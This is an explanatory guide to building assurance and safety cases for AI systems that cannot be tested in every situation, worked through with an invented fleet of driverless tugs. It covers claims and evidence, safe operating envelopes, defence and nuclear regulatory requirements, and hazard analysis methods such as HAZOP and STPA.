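# Assurance cases for AI systems that cannot be tested in every situation

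## What an assurance case is and why its evidence is never complete

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Nuclear, rail and offshore operators have written safety cases for decades, and developers now write them for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless vehicles. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) ties every assurance case to "a defined application in a defined environment". A case that a vehicle is safe on a factory road therefore doesn't show that it is safe on a motorway.

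This kind of argument is harder to make for an AI system because nobody can test the system in every situation it will meet. The case has to combine a risk analysis, evidence from the situations examined, and arguments that extend this evidence to other situations or show that the remaining risk is limited and manageable.

### The parts of a case

Take an invented company that runs four driverless tugs, the small tractors that pull trailers, on a closed industrial site. An AI component reads the camera images and decides when to stop for a person. The four tugs run 10,000 hours a year in total, and the company's target is at most one person struck per million hours. (These figures make for easy arithmetic. None of them is a recommended limit.)

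One small piece of the company's safety case concerns the brakes, which involve no AI at all:

- Claim: on the site's paved roads, a loaded tug can brake to a halt within the distance its cameras cover.
- Argument: stopping distance grows with load, speed and downhill slope, so a tug that passes with all three at their permitted maximum also passes with anything less.
- Evidence: records of braking tests at full load and top permitted speed, down the steepest ramp, in the wet.
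- Assumption: mechanics replace tyres and brake pads before they wear past the maker's limits.

The claim is a statement that can turn out true or false. The argument is the reason those test records bear on the claim. The assumption is something the author relies on without proving it, and if the mechanics skip their checks, the argument fails however good the tests were. The context is stated in the claim by the words "on the site's paved roads", so this piece of the case gives no support for safety on gravel.

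A full case links many such pieces. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, writing for KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standards work, give an example. A product is safe if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. Each premise becomes a claim that needs its own support, until every branch ends in evidence.

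Engineers usually draw these trees in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are "goals" in rectangles, reasoning steps are "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes, and a hollow diamond marks a branch not yet developed. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. The consultancy Adelard developed the other notation and describes it on its page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. It has only the three elements in its name, and the argument element is optional, so the author may link a claim directly to its support if the audience will find the step obvious. Leaving out the argument is harmless for the brakes but risky for the AI, because that step is usually the weakest part of the case. Neither notation makes an argument any truer, as SCSC warns in its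 own standard.

### From reactors to machine learning

According to the short history in *Safety Cases*, the practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, but its conceptual basis dates from the 1990s. Early nuclear cases were narratives about a design and its rationale. In the late 1970s, British engineers preparing a case for a reactor with a computer-based shutdown system found no good way to fit the computers into the narrative. They began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. By the late 1990s, Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* listed military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and the nuclear industry as fields that required explicit safety cases.

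The defence sector also did much to extend assurance cases to AI. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) sponsored *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which has outline arguments for hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors that use machine learning, and systems that change over time. Adler and Kläs explain that assurance cases suit a technology that nobody has enough experience using in safety-critical settings yet. Writing a prescriptive standard requires that experience, because someone has to know which rules work.

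The newest candidates for assurance cases are AI agents, which pursue goals by choosing their own steps and tools. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", which is meant to use such agents to scan intelligence and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. Two months later, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined what testing could establish about such systems.

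### Why the evidence runs out

Incomplete evidence is an old problem in engineering. Engineers don't test brakes in every situation. They test a few bad combinations of conditions and use physics to predict the rest, since they know that heavier loads and steeper descents lengthen the stopping distance. With a learned component, they have no comparable physics to predict its behavior in untested situations, and several other factors widen the gap in the evidence.

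One of them is the sheer number of inputs. A small grey picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of those pictures are static. To help testers decide where to spend their effort, Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide for non-specialists, sorts inputs into four domains:

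| Domain | What belongs to it | On the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept, nonsense included | Every possible camera frame |
| Operational | The part of the input domain that the algorithm would expect to receive in use | Frames of the site's roads, with people, trailers, rain and low sun |
| Failure | The part of the operational domain that may arrive when a related subsystem fails | Frames from a cracked lens |
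| Adversarial | The part of the operational domain that may arrive under deliberate attack | Frames of a jacket with a pattern that hides its wearer from the AI |

The nesting is the useful bit. A tester may ignore the static, but the cracked lens and the trick jacket both lie inside the operational domain, and a test set of clean, honest frames leaves them out. (Dstl's operational domain is a set of inputs. It is easy to confuse with the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the range of places, weather, speeds and users that a system's designers had in mind.)

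Even within the operational domain, there are too many situations to test them all. Suppose ten things can vary, such as the light, the rain, the load, and the clothing and posture of the person in the road, and each has ten settings. Testing all ten billion combinations at one second each would take more than 300 years, so testers use a sample. A sample is enough for the brakes, as above, but nobody has a comparable rule for a neural network. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that such networks are usually not robust on inputs they have not seen, and point to attacks that fool one by altering a single pixel. A tug that stops for a person in grey overalls, and for a person in the rain, may still miss a person in grey overalls in the rain. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a US defence manual on developmental testing, says that black-box AI components result in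 "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

The risk of harm is concentrated in a tiny part of the operating time. For most of its hours a tug has nobody in front of it, and those hours provide no evidence about whether it stops for people. Most encounters are easy ones, such as an upright adult crossing in daylight. If the tugs ever strike someone, it will more likely be a mechanic kneeling behind a trailer to pick up a dropped spanner. Rueß and Burton describe edge cases, or "black swans", as conditions that were previously unknown or could not have been known. Waiting for accidents to reveal them would take too long here, because at exactly the target rate this fleet would strike one person every hundred years on average. Statistically, a clean record rules out less than most people expect.

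For ordinary software, engineers break a broad requirement into narrower ones until each is precise enough to check. They cannot break down "Stop for people" this way because no engineer has written out which arrangements of pixels are a person. That is a large part of why the company used machine learning. Dstl observes that much of the requirement is contained, imprecisely, in the training data, as examples of what to do. A passed test therefore doesn't confirm that the system meets a detailed requirement, because none has been written, and a failed test gives little hint of what to change in the algorithm. Rueß and Burton call the difference between the function people intended and the one they managed to specify the "semantic gap".

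Normative oracles, which score a system's behaviour against what its users want, are a partial way around this. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed them in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They point out that it may be hard to choose a good path over rough ground, but it is easy to recognise afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. For the tug, an equally simple oracle is whether it hit anybody. This is enough to judge one run, but not to decide how many runs are needed, or which ones.

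Finally, operating conditions can drift away from those in the tests, as when a new contractor arrives in different overalls or a new warehouse puts a crossing in shade. The system can change too. Dstl holds that testing mostly gives confidence in the specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware that testers used, so a new processor means new tests. Richard and colleagues observe that an AI agent that keeps a memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even when nobody has updated it.

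### Who does what: risk analysis, evidence, extension

Now suppose the company reports that the AI never failed to stop for a person in 30,000 hours on the site and 270,000 hours in simulation. Together, these are less than a third of the million hours in the target, and nine-tenths of them were simulated.

The risk analysis has to establish how someone could get hurt and in which conditions, including those for which the company has no data, such as the kneeling mechanic. The UK nuclear regulator includes this in its definition of a safety case, which *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* reproduces. Under that definition, the documents describe the risk in terms of the hazards and the measures against them, and link claims to evidence through arguments. The evidence records what the AI did in the conditions that someone examined. An extension argument gives a reason to believe that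 the test results also hold in conditions nobody examined, or fail there only within limits. The reason might be something about the AI or something outside it, such as a separate bumper switch that limits the harm by cutting the power on contact.

"Extension argument" is not a settled term. In the GSN standard, "extension" means an add-on to the notation, such as the symbols for modular arguments. Other writers use generalisation, extrapolation, representativeness or coverage, which differ slightly in meaning. Coverage describes the sample, while generalisation describes how the algorithm behaves away from its training examples. Dstl further separates mathematical coverage, such as evenly spaced inputs, from coverage that is meaningful in context, such as similar numbers of images from each kind of weather. A high coverage figure becomes an extension argument only when someone adds a reason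 to expect the system to behave between the tested points as it does at them.

If the company skips the risk analysis, testing drifts towards whatever is easy to stage. The 270,000 simulated hours might contain only upright walkers, and no one would notice because no one had written down what they should contain. To guard against this, Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, starts with the properties the finished case should have and works back through the arguments it needs to the evidence, the measurements and finally the instruments. Without evidence, the company has only a list of possible hazards and an untested theory about them. A missing extension argument is harder to spot, since everything in the file may be true. The hazard list can be thorough and the test record perfect, and the reader fills in the missing step without noticing.

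Richard and colleagues divide a case slightly differently, into claims, evidence and argument, but their main concern is the same missing step. They write that claims and evidence without a sound argument "create the appearance of assurance while leaving the inference unexamined". They used 240 documented testing practices to identify eight assumptions that testers make about the thing under test, and judged that the properties of AI agents weaken all eight. This weakens the argument, so even accurate test results can fail to support the conclusion.

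They credit their three-way division to Tate and colleagues, and say the argument explains why evidence from specific conditions supports a claim about the system "as fielded". The 2016 definition was "An argument relating the evidence to the dependability claim", where dependability includes safety, reliability and security. The later paper added the emphasis on the fielded system, but Tate and colleagues had already seen the difficulty. They said the limited ability to model the uncertainties of real operating contexts sets these systems apart from traditional ones, and proposed licensing a system only for stated missions in stated contexts. They also said a licence reflects enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not proof beyond all doubt.

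Richard and colleagues also offer a practical way to examine a test record. Evidence comes from testing a particular article under particular conditions, at sampled points, with chosen measures, and it supports a claim about the fielded system only so far as each of these matches real use. For the tugs, the article is the software, and the version that will go into service may not have driven all 300,000 hours if the company retrained it halfway. The conditions include simulated rain, which may not look like real rain to the AI. If it doesn't, the algorithm has been getting great marks "in the wrong subject", as Dstl puts it. The sampled points may not include people kneeling. The measure, "never failed to stop", may count a stop with a hand's width to spare the same as one with ten metres.

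The company has found no negative evidence in 300,000 hours, which is itself a reason for some suspicion. Dstl advises people who build a case to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

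## Stating the claim and setting the safe operating envelope

People must decide what would count as negative evidence before they can look for it. Suppose the company's safety case opened with the claim "The tugs are safe around people." After an accident, the safety case's author could reply that the victim had been careless, that an older version of the software was to blame, or that one accident in so many hours still counts as safe. The claim is too vague for an accident to disprove, and for the same reason no test result can support it.

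### A claim that can fail

A better version is longer and duller:

> Over the next twelve months, the company's four tugs, running software version 3.2 and pulling trailers on the site's paved roads among briefed staff, will strike at most one person per million driving hours.

| Part of the claim | On the tug | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Four tugs, software version 3.2 | The company counts good results from software it no longer runs |
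| Use | Pulling trailers | Someone pushes a stuck lorry with a tug and assumes the case covers it |
| Place | The site's paved roads | A manager sends a tug across gravel |
| Users and bystanders | Briefed staff | A party of schoolchildren visits |
| Harm | Striking a person | People argue over whether a bruise counts |
| Rate | At most one per million driving hours | Any accident record fits the word "rarely" |
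| Period | The next twelve months | The claim outlives the site it described |

"Strike" and "driving hours" still need definitions. The company might count any contact between a person and a moving tug or trailer as a strike, even if no one is hurt. Driving hours should exclude time spent parked, or the company could lower its strike rate by leaving the tugs switched on overnight. With those definitions, the fleet's record could show that the claim is probably false. If the claim were true, the fleet would have about a 1 in 100 chance of striking anyone in its 10,000 hours that year, so a single strike would be strong evidence against it.

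Naming a version helps only if that version does not change. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that remain fixed for integration and use. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ties each claim to a similar list of details and adds the authority structure, which for the tug includes whether a shift supervisor may override a stop.

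*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), makes the top claim cover the system's whole operational life. A claim limited to "while operating in permitted conditions" would be easier to defend, but after almost any accident the company could find some condition that the tug had breached. Under the top claim, SACE puts one claim for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it, whether a human has taken over as planned or the system has strayed. So if a tug strikes someone in a cloudburst, the strike counts against the target, even though the tug should have been parked by then.

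Their top claim uses the phrase "sufficiently safe", which would mean as little as "safe around people" if they didn't require a definition. They leave that definition to others because it depends on ethics, law and how people perceive the risk.

### Three ranges that people confuse

"Permitted conditions" could mean any of three things. The operational design domain (ODD), as before, is what the designers had in mind. The demonstrated range is where someone has shown that the system works. The safe operating envelope is where the case claims that the system is safe to run, and it has margins: its edge lies some way short of the point where things go wrong. On the tug, they might look like this:

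| Range | Speed | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Up to 15 km/h | All weathers |
| Demonstrated range | Up to 12 km/h | Dry to moderate rain; heavy rain blinded the sensors |
| Safe operating envelope | Up to 10 km/h | Dry to moderate rain; the tugs stop before it turns heavy |

The ODD in the brochure includes running the tugs at 15 km/h in a storm, so someone who mistakes the ODD for the envelope will run them that way. Confusing the demonstrated range with the envelope is a subtler mistake. The envelope is a region that includes untested conditions between the tested points, and only an extension argument can justify including them.

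Official documents use "ODD" in more than one sense. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British directive better known as JSP 936, refers in one paragraph to the ODD for which developers designed a model. In another, the "approved ODD" is the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues, the European aviation regulator's approach to certifying AI uses a concept of operations, an operational domain and a separate ODD for the AI component. The distinction between the last two is worth borrowing for the tug. Its operational domain covers roads and weather, but the AI receives only images, so the AI's ODD also has to cover things like brightness and lens dirt. Readers of a safety case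 should check which meaning of "ODD" its author intends.

### Aircraft, reactors and cars

The envelope idea is familiar from aviation. Engineers plot an aircraft's speed against the load on its wings in a turn or a gust, and draw a line around the safe combinations. If the pilot flies too slowly, the wing stalls, and pulling too hard on the controls at high speed can break the structure. At low speed the wing stalls before it can generate a damaging load, so the safe load depends on the speed, and separate limits on each can't describe the region exactly. Designers also add an explicit margin. In large passenger aircraft, they typically allow for manoeuvres that load the wings to 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, then make the structure strong enough to survive 1.5 times that load.

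Canada's nuclear industry also made managing the envelope a duty of the operator. CSA Group's *Requirements for the safe operating envelope of nuclear power plants* (2019), known as N290.15, defines the envelope as the set of limits on operating parameters and conditions on equipment that safe operation requires. An item belongs in the envelope if the operator is responsible for showing compliance and correcting any breach. CSA Group also expects the operator to record the source of each limit, avoid operating outside the envelope, promptly detect when this happens, and specify how to return to it.

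*REGDOC-2.3.4, Operations Programs for Reactor Facilities*, from the Canadian nuclear regulator CNSC, places even stricter duties on operators. An operator must never intentionally exceed the limits. If the plant exceeds them, staff must act immediately to bring it back, following procedures that already specify the actions and response times. The limits must also cover what to do when safety equipment is unavailable, so the envelope shrinks when something breaks. CNSC advises operators not to justify a temporary departure solely with a probabilistic risk assessment. By the same standard, the tug company shouldn't justify an hour's driving in heavy rain solely by arguing that a collision was unlikely.

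Makers of automated cars describe the cars' limits with an operational design domain (ODD). Hawkins and colleagues describe a taxonomy by the US road safety agency NHTSA, which drew on more than 50 sources and came with sample ODDs for particular functions, such as automated highway driving. An ODD applies to a function rather than to the whole car, so the same car might drive itself in a motorway traffic jam and need a human everywhere else.

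An aeronautical engineer can calculate roughly where a wing will stall, and a reactor's limits come from a safety analysis. But a limit such as "daylight, dry, motorway" for a self-driving car only describes conditions. It doesn't show how close the car is to failure at dusk. Limits on learned components are often like this, so their safety margins need some other support.

### Describing the place of work

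Before setting any limits, the company needs to know what varies on its site. The first stage of SACE has four activities: defining what the system does on its own, describing the domain, describing the scenarios within it, and arguing that these descriptions are good enough.

The first activity includes identifying the work that the system relies on people to do. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load its packages safely. The tug likewise relies on someone to couple the trailers, and that person stands between two vehicles while doing it.

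The hard part of describing the domain is choosing the level of detail. A description that lists only "doors" may hide that some are translucent, and a laser scanner may not detect those. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse, since children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But every extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse. The company would do well to split "people" into standing and kneeling, and "doors" into solid ones and plastic strip curtains. It can probably leave out the colour of the doors until a test result suggests that colour matters. Hawkins and colleagues expect this kind of revision, and also want the description to include things that the system encounters but that play no part in its task, such as a delivery van turning round in the yard.

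A scenario adds time. A tug and a walker near a corner make a scene, and when both reach the corner from different sides they make a scenario. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment like a city street. The dangerous ones are those that fall inside the domain but that nobody has identified, because no one assesses them or plans for them. To shrink that group, they recommend reviews by people with varied experience, simulations that show reviewers what a written scenario means, and comparison with field data. At the site, the reviewers should include a mechanic, who knows where people kneel. (Working out which of these scenarios could hurt someone is hazard identification, a separate job.)

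### Setting the limits

The company can now set its envelope in five steps: choose variables that the system can measure, find the limit of each, add a margin, examine combinations of variables, and decide how to detect and respond to excursions. An excursion is any operation outside the envelope, even if no one notices it.

Speed is an easy variable because the wheels measure it. To find its limit, the company needs three more numbers. Besides its cameras, each tug has a laser scanner that detects a person at up to 5 m. The cameras see further, so the company calculates with the scanner's range. The system takes 0.5 s to react, and the brakes slow a fully loaded tug by 2 m/s² on the steepest wet ramp. If *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking, then:

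stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 10 km/h, or 2.78 m/s, the tug travels 1.4 m before the brakes act and 1.9 m while braking, for a total of 3.3 m. At 15 km/h it needs 6.4 m to stop, so it would still be moving at about 9 km/h when it reached a person standing 5 m away. Setting the stopping distance to 5 m gives *v*² + 2*v* = 20, so the speed limit with no safety margin is 3.58 m/s, or 12.9 km/h.

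The company chooses 10 km/h, which leaves a margin of 1.7 m for errors in the other numbers. The tug would still stop within 5 m if the reaction time rose from 0.5 s to 1.1 s, or if the braking fell to 1.1 m/s², with everything else as planned.

Two changes that are safe separately can cause a collision together. A reaction time of 0.9 s alone gives a stopping distance of 4.4 m, and so does braking of 1.3 m/s² alone. Together they give 5.5 m, and the tug hits the person. Dust could cause both, since the software might need more scans to tell a person from a cloud of dust, and tyres grip less on a dusty road. An engineer who checks each variable separately, with the others at their normal values, will not find this collision.

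The formula also implicitly assumes that the person stands still. At 10 km/h the tug takes 1.9 s to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.6 m in that time, which is more than the whole margin. The company has to either state in its assurance case that nobody keeps walking towards a moving tug, and support that claim, or lower the speed.

Rain needs different treatment because no formula connects it to what the AI can see. The company excludes heavy rain because it blinds the sensors, so the company has to measure rain with something else, such as a gauge on a roof. If the gauge reports once a minute, a tug at 10 km/h can travel 167 m through a downpour before the next reading. The company therefore needs faster readings or an alarm that goes off while the rain is still moderate.

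CNSC's rules for reactors distinguish the limits for normal operation, the settings at which safety systems act, and the safety limits. For the tug, the normal operating limit would be 10 km/h and the safety limit 12.9 km/h. The automatic brake would act between these speeds, early enough to keep the tug from reaching 12.9 km/h.

A tug can usually respond safely to an excursion by stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that no response is safe for every machine, since a robot that halts while balancing or carrying a load may cause harm. Even a tug shouldn't stop across the fire engine's route, so the company should choose the tug's stopping places in advance. The components that enforce these limits and responses need a separate argument.

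### What British defence policy requires

JSP 936 has five paragraphs that bear directly on the envelope. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice.

| Paragraph | What the project team has to do | On the tug |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (should) | Where possible, collect verification data separately from training data; cover the breadth of the ODD, with edge cases inside, on and beyond its boundary | New images of people in moderate rain, in rain at the limit and in heavy rain |
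| 170 (must) | Demonstrate the AI across the ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases | Runs at 10 km/h with a full load and a kneeling dummy |
| 171 (must) | Demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the ODD | A run in heavy rain to see whether the tug stops |
| 177 (must) | Define the approved ODD clearly in the operating context | A list of limits that the dispatcher can read and apply |
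| 179 (must) | Monitor the operating environment at a rate that suits the context, so that the system stays within the ODD | A rain gauge that reports often enough |

Paragraph 171 is the most demanding because the conditions outside the ODD are unlimited, so the team can only sample them. A later paragraph narrows the task slightly by requiring assurance wherever one may reasonably expect excursions, including any that an enemy might cause. The Ministry of Defence gives no figure for the monitoring rate or the size of a margin, so each team has to justify its own. It describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

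The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), a safety policy for military equipment in general, advises teams to set the operating envelope during concept and design. Teams may also consider likely uses outside the envelope at that stage, so that they understand the risks before anyone asks for an exception. If maintenance or training later falls short, the organisation may need to impose tighter limits until it has fixed the problem. For example, a tug with overdue brake checks might have to run at 5 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in 1.2 m.

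### How narrow to make it

Limiting every tug to 5 km/h and to dry days would make assurance easier, with fewer conditions to test and wider margins. But a tug at half the speed needs twice the driving time to move the same trailers. The company's target is a rate per hour, so slow tugs that only just met it would strike twice as many people per trailer moved as faster tugs that only just met it. The slower speed therefore improves safety only if it cuts the hourly risk by more than half.

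A system also leaves a narrow envelope more often. If the tugs had to stop for any drizzle, they would stop on many more days, and each stop would block a road and require someone to go out to them. Staff who deal with daily stops for harmless drizzle will start overriding them, and may keep doing so when the rain is heavy.

For some systems, a narrow envelope removes the reason for using AI at all. In *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Dstl says that autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to the unexpected, and that this same ability makes them hard to assure. A tug on a closed site can do its job without most of this ability, but a rescue robot can't.

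The usual compromise is to start with a narrow operating envelope. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, propose that ships begin with little autonomy in well-defined envelopes, and that operators relax the constraints as evidence accumulates. They would also use tight envelopes to make some difficult technologies possible to assure, for example by restricting a system's freedom to learn in service. Their collision-avoidance example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the approach without showing that it works at sea. The approach also depends on early operation producing relevant evidence. A thousand hours in sunshine help little in deciding whether a system can operate safely in rain, so any widening in service needs evidence about the conditions to be added.

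### Limits that nobody can measure

The company would also like the tugs to stop in any unusual scene, but no instrument measures how unusual a scene is. A scene is unusual only compared with something, presumably the training images, and the network may process two scenes very differently even if they look alike to an engineer. Software can score how much a new image differs from the training set, or how confident the AI is, but these scores only approximate the limit the company wants, and they can be wrong in both directions. A low sun might stop the tugs every evening, while a person under a grey tarpaulin might score as ordinary road.

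Excluding kneeling people from the envelope creates a worse problem. The tug would have to recognise a kneeling person to detect that it had left the envelope, and it may not be able to do that reliably. If it could, the company wouldn't need the exclusion.

Where the tug can't measure a condition, people may be able to control it. The company could fence off the repair area, or forbid anyone to kneel on a road while the tugs are running. The case then depends on people obeying the rule, and someone has to check that they do. Without such controls, kneeling people stay inside the envelope, and the company needs evidence that the tugs stop for them. A careful company will want that evidence even if it has the rule, because a mechanic who drops a spanner behind a trailer will probably kneel to pick it up without thinking about the rule.

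## Analysing the risks and finding where evidence is missing

The company's plans include the kneeling mechanic because someone happened to think of him. Risk analysis is an organised way to identify such people before a tug encounters them, and to decide which situations to spend the test budget on.

The company's target allows the fleet 0.01 strikes a year. Leaving aside the laser scanner for now, suppose that someone kneels in a tug's path 20 times a year. If the AI missed one kneeling person in ten, the tugs would strike two people a year, or 200 times the allowance. If it missed one in ten thousand, they would strike 0.002 people a year, a fifth of the allowance. The company has never tested the AI on kneeling people, so it doesn't know which figure is nearer the truth. Fifty staged runs with a kneeling dummy would almost certainly expose a one-in-ten miss rate. The company would learn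 very little from fifty more runs with an upright walker in daylight, because the AI's 300,000 hours already include upright walkers throughout.

### Guide words

The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* names HAZOP and STPA as the two methods engineers most commonly use to analyse hazards in autonomous driving. Brainstorming and checklists have worked less well there, mainly because there are so many situations to consider.

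HAZOP (hazard and operability study) originated in chemical plants in the early 1960s. A team takes one function of the system at a time, writes down what it is supposed to do, and uses a list of guide words to identify ways it could go wrong. For each plausible deviation, the team records the causes, effects and existing safeguards, and decides whether the design needs to change.

Guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" suit pipes and valves. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, took five guide words from a version of HAZOP for software and redefined them for a robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. A team could apply the same five to the tug's function of stopping for people:

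| Guide word | Meaning | On the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot doesn't act when it should | The AI doesn't stop for the kneeling mechanic |
| Commission | The robot acts without a valid reason | The tug stops dead for a shadow, and a van runs into its trailer |
| Early | The robot acts too soon | The tug stops for a distant walker, then sets off again just as he steps out |
| Late | The robot acts too late | The AI takes 1.2 s to react, so the tug needs 5.3 m to stop and has only 5 m |
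| Value | The robot uses or produces a wrong quantity | The AI places a person a metre to the left of where she is |

HAZOP can miss hazards in the intended design, because the team looks for departures from that design and so tends to assume that the design itself is safe. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies four guide words to driverless delivery vans in a depot and finds eight hazards, each a way that a van could hit a pedestrian. It also requires a van to stop if it loses contact with the depot's computers for more than three seconds, on the grounds that a van at 15 mph covers 10 m, the range of its sensors, in that time. The van would actually cover 20 m. The guide words would prompt an analyst to look for ways in which the van might break the three-second rule, but not to check the rule itself.

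### Control loops

Nancy Leveson of MIT built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, applies it to a machine much like the tug, which carries goods around an industrial site. On the tug, the four steps might go like this:

1. Losses and hazards. The company lists what it can't accept, such as an injury or a wrecked trailer. It then lists the states of the system that could lead there, such as "a tug moves while someone is between it and its trailer". Turning a hazard round gives a constraint: no tug may move while someone is in that gap.
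2. Control structure. The team draws who commands what, and what information comes back. The shift supervisor commands the dispatch software, the software commands the tugs, and each tug's AI commands its motor and brakes. Cameras, wheel sensors and a sensor on the coupling latch provide the feedback.
3. Unsafe control actions. For each command, the team considers four ways to cause a hazard: failing to give it, giving it at all, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or applying it too long. One result for the command "depart" is that the software sends a tug off while a person is still at the coupling.
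4. Causal scenarios, which Berger calls loss scenarios. The team works out why that could happen. The software takes a closed latch as the sign that the person has finished, but people close the latch first and then reach back in to plug in the trailer's lights.

Nothing has failed in that scenario, since the latch sensor is right and the software follows its design. The company could fix the problem with a departure button that nobody can reach from the gap. Stefanakos and colleagues found many hazards of this type in their X-ray robot, including premature actions and misunderstandings about the system's state. They analysed a design on paper, so their results don't show how often these problems occur.

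The last step is harder with a learned component. A causal scenario usually refers to a controller's decision rules, and nobody can write those down for the tug's AI. The team can write "the AI doesn't recognise a kneeling person", but it can't explain why or say which kneeling people the AI will miss. At that point the company has to move from reasoning about the design to collecting images and test runs.

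Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image generators. They found that they could use STPA's steps on all three, but had to adapt them for opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs, to a different degree for each system. They didn't compare STPA with another method, so their study can't show whether it finds more than HAZOP.

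### Decisions and mistaken beliefs

SACE, the University of York method, is a third approach, in which Hawkins and colleagues start from the points where the system has to choose. When a person may be on the path, for example, the tug can carry on, slow down, go round or stop. For each option, the analyst records the outcome for every combination of what is really there and what the system takes to be there (its "belief state").

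Some outcomes are obvious, such as the tug carrying on and hitting a person the system has not registered. Working through the combinations also turns up less obvious cases. The system may register the person, but the tug still carries on. Or the system may register a person who isn't there and stop the tug so suddenly that another vehicle hits it from behind. The analyst also considers what changes the severity, since a collision that bruises an adult might break a child's bones.

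Hawkins and colleagues then write each hazardous scenario in a fixed form: what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision. For example, "The tug is following its route, a mechanic is kneeling on the road, and the tug keeps its speed." They leave out the belief because it is only a possible cause, and this helps the company remember to gather evidence on more than one cause. Tests on still images could show that the AI misses kneeling people, but not that it detects them and predicts they will move out of the way.

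### Does the choice of method matter?

Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, compared STPA with HAZOP on a driverless carrier that shares its roads with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two others used HAZOP, working from the same description of the system for about the same time. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios. STPA helped more with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, but it took more expertise and produced a lot of text.

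This is only weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because the researchers judged them by the participants' experience and didn't report how many scenarios each team found. The teams had also exchanged some ideas at the start. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that STPA's official handbook gives no direct references for its claim that STPA has always found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more.

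Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods on automatic emergency braking, using a model of whether people will accept and use a technology. This helps a manager decide which training to buy. The company would also like to know how many real hazards each method misses, but neither of these study designs can measure that. In the meantime, it can follow Stefanakos and colleagues in using guide words to find technical and procedural deviations and STPA to analyse interactions between people and the machine.

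### Hazards without a fault

Many safety standards deal with faults, such as a broken cable or a software crash. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller argues that for systems with learned components, engineers must also examine weaknesses in algorithms that work as built. For example, Pandey and colleagues followed ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on faults, when they analysed the eight hazards in the depot. The causes they list include lost brakes, lost sensing and faulty predictions, but not a sensor that works as built and still fails to detect a person.

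ISO 21448 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault. The tugs aren't road vehicles, but the company can borrow the standard's division of situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An upright walker in daylight, for whom the tug stops | Heavy rain, which blinds the sensors |
| Unknown | Orange trailers, which nobody has tested and the AI handles well | A contractor's mirror, propped against a wall, that shows the cameras an empty road |

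(The company, of course, couldn't fill in the bottom row.)

Analysis and trials move situations from the bottom row to the top. This improves safety only when the company acts on what it has learned. Once somebody notices the mirror, the company can ban mirrors near the roads, or retrain the AI and test it with mirrors. If the remedy works, mirrors become known and not hazardous.

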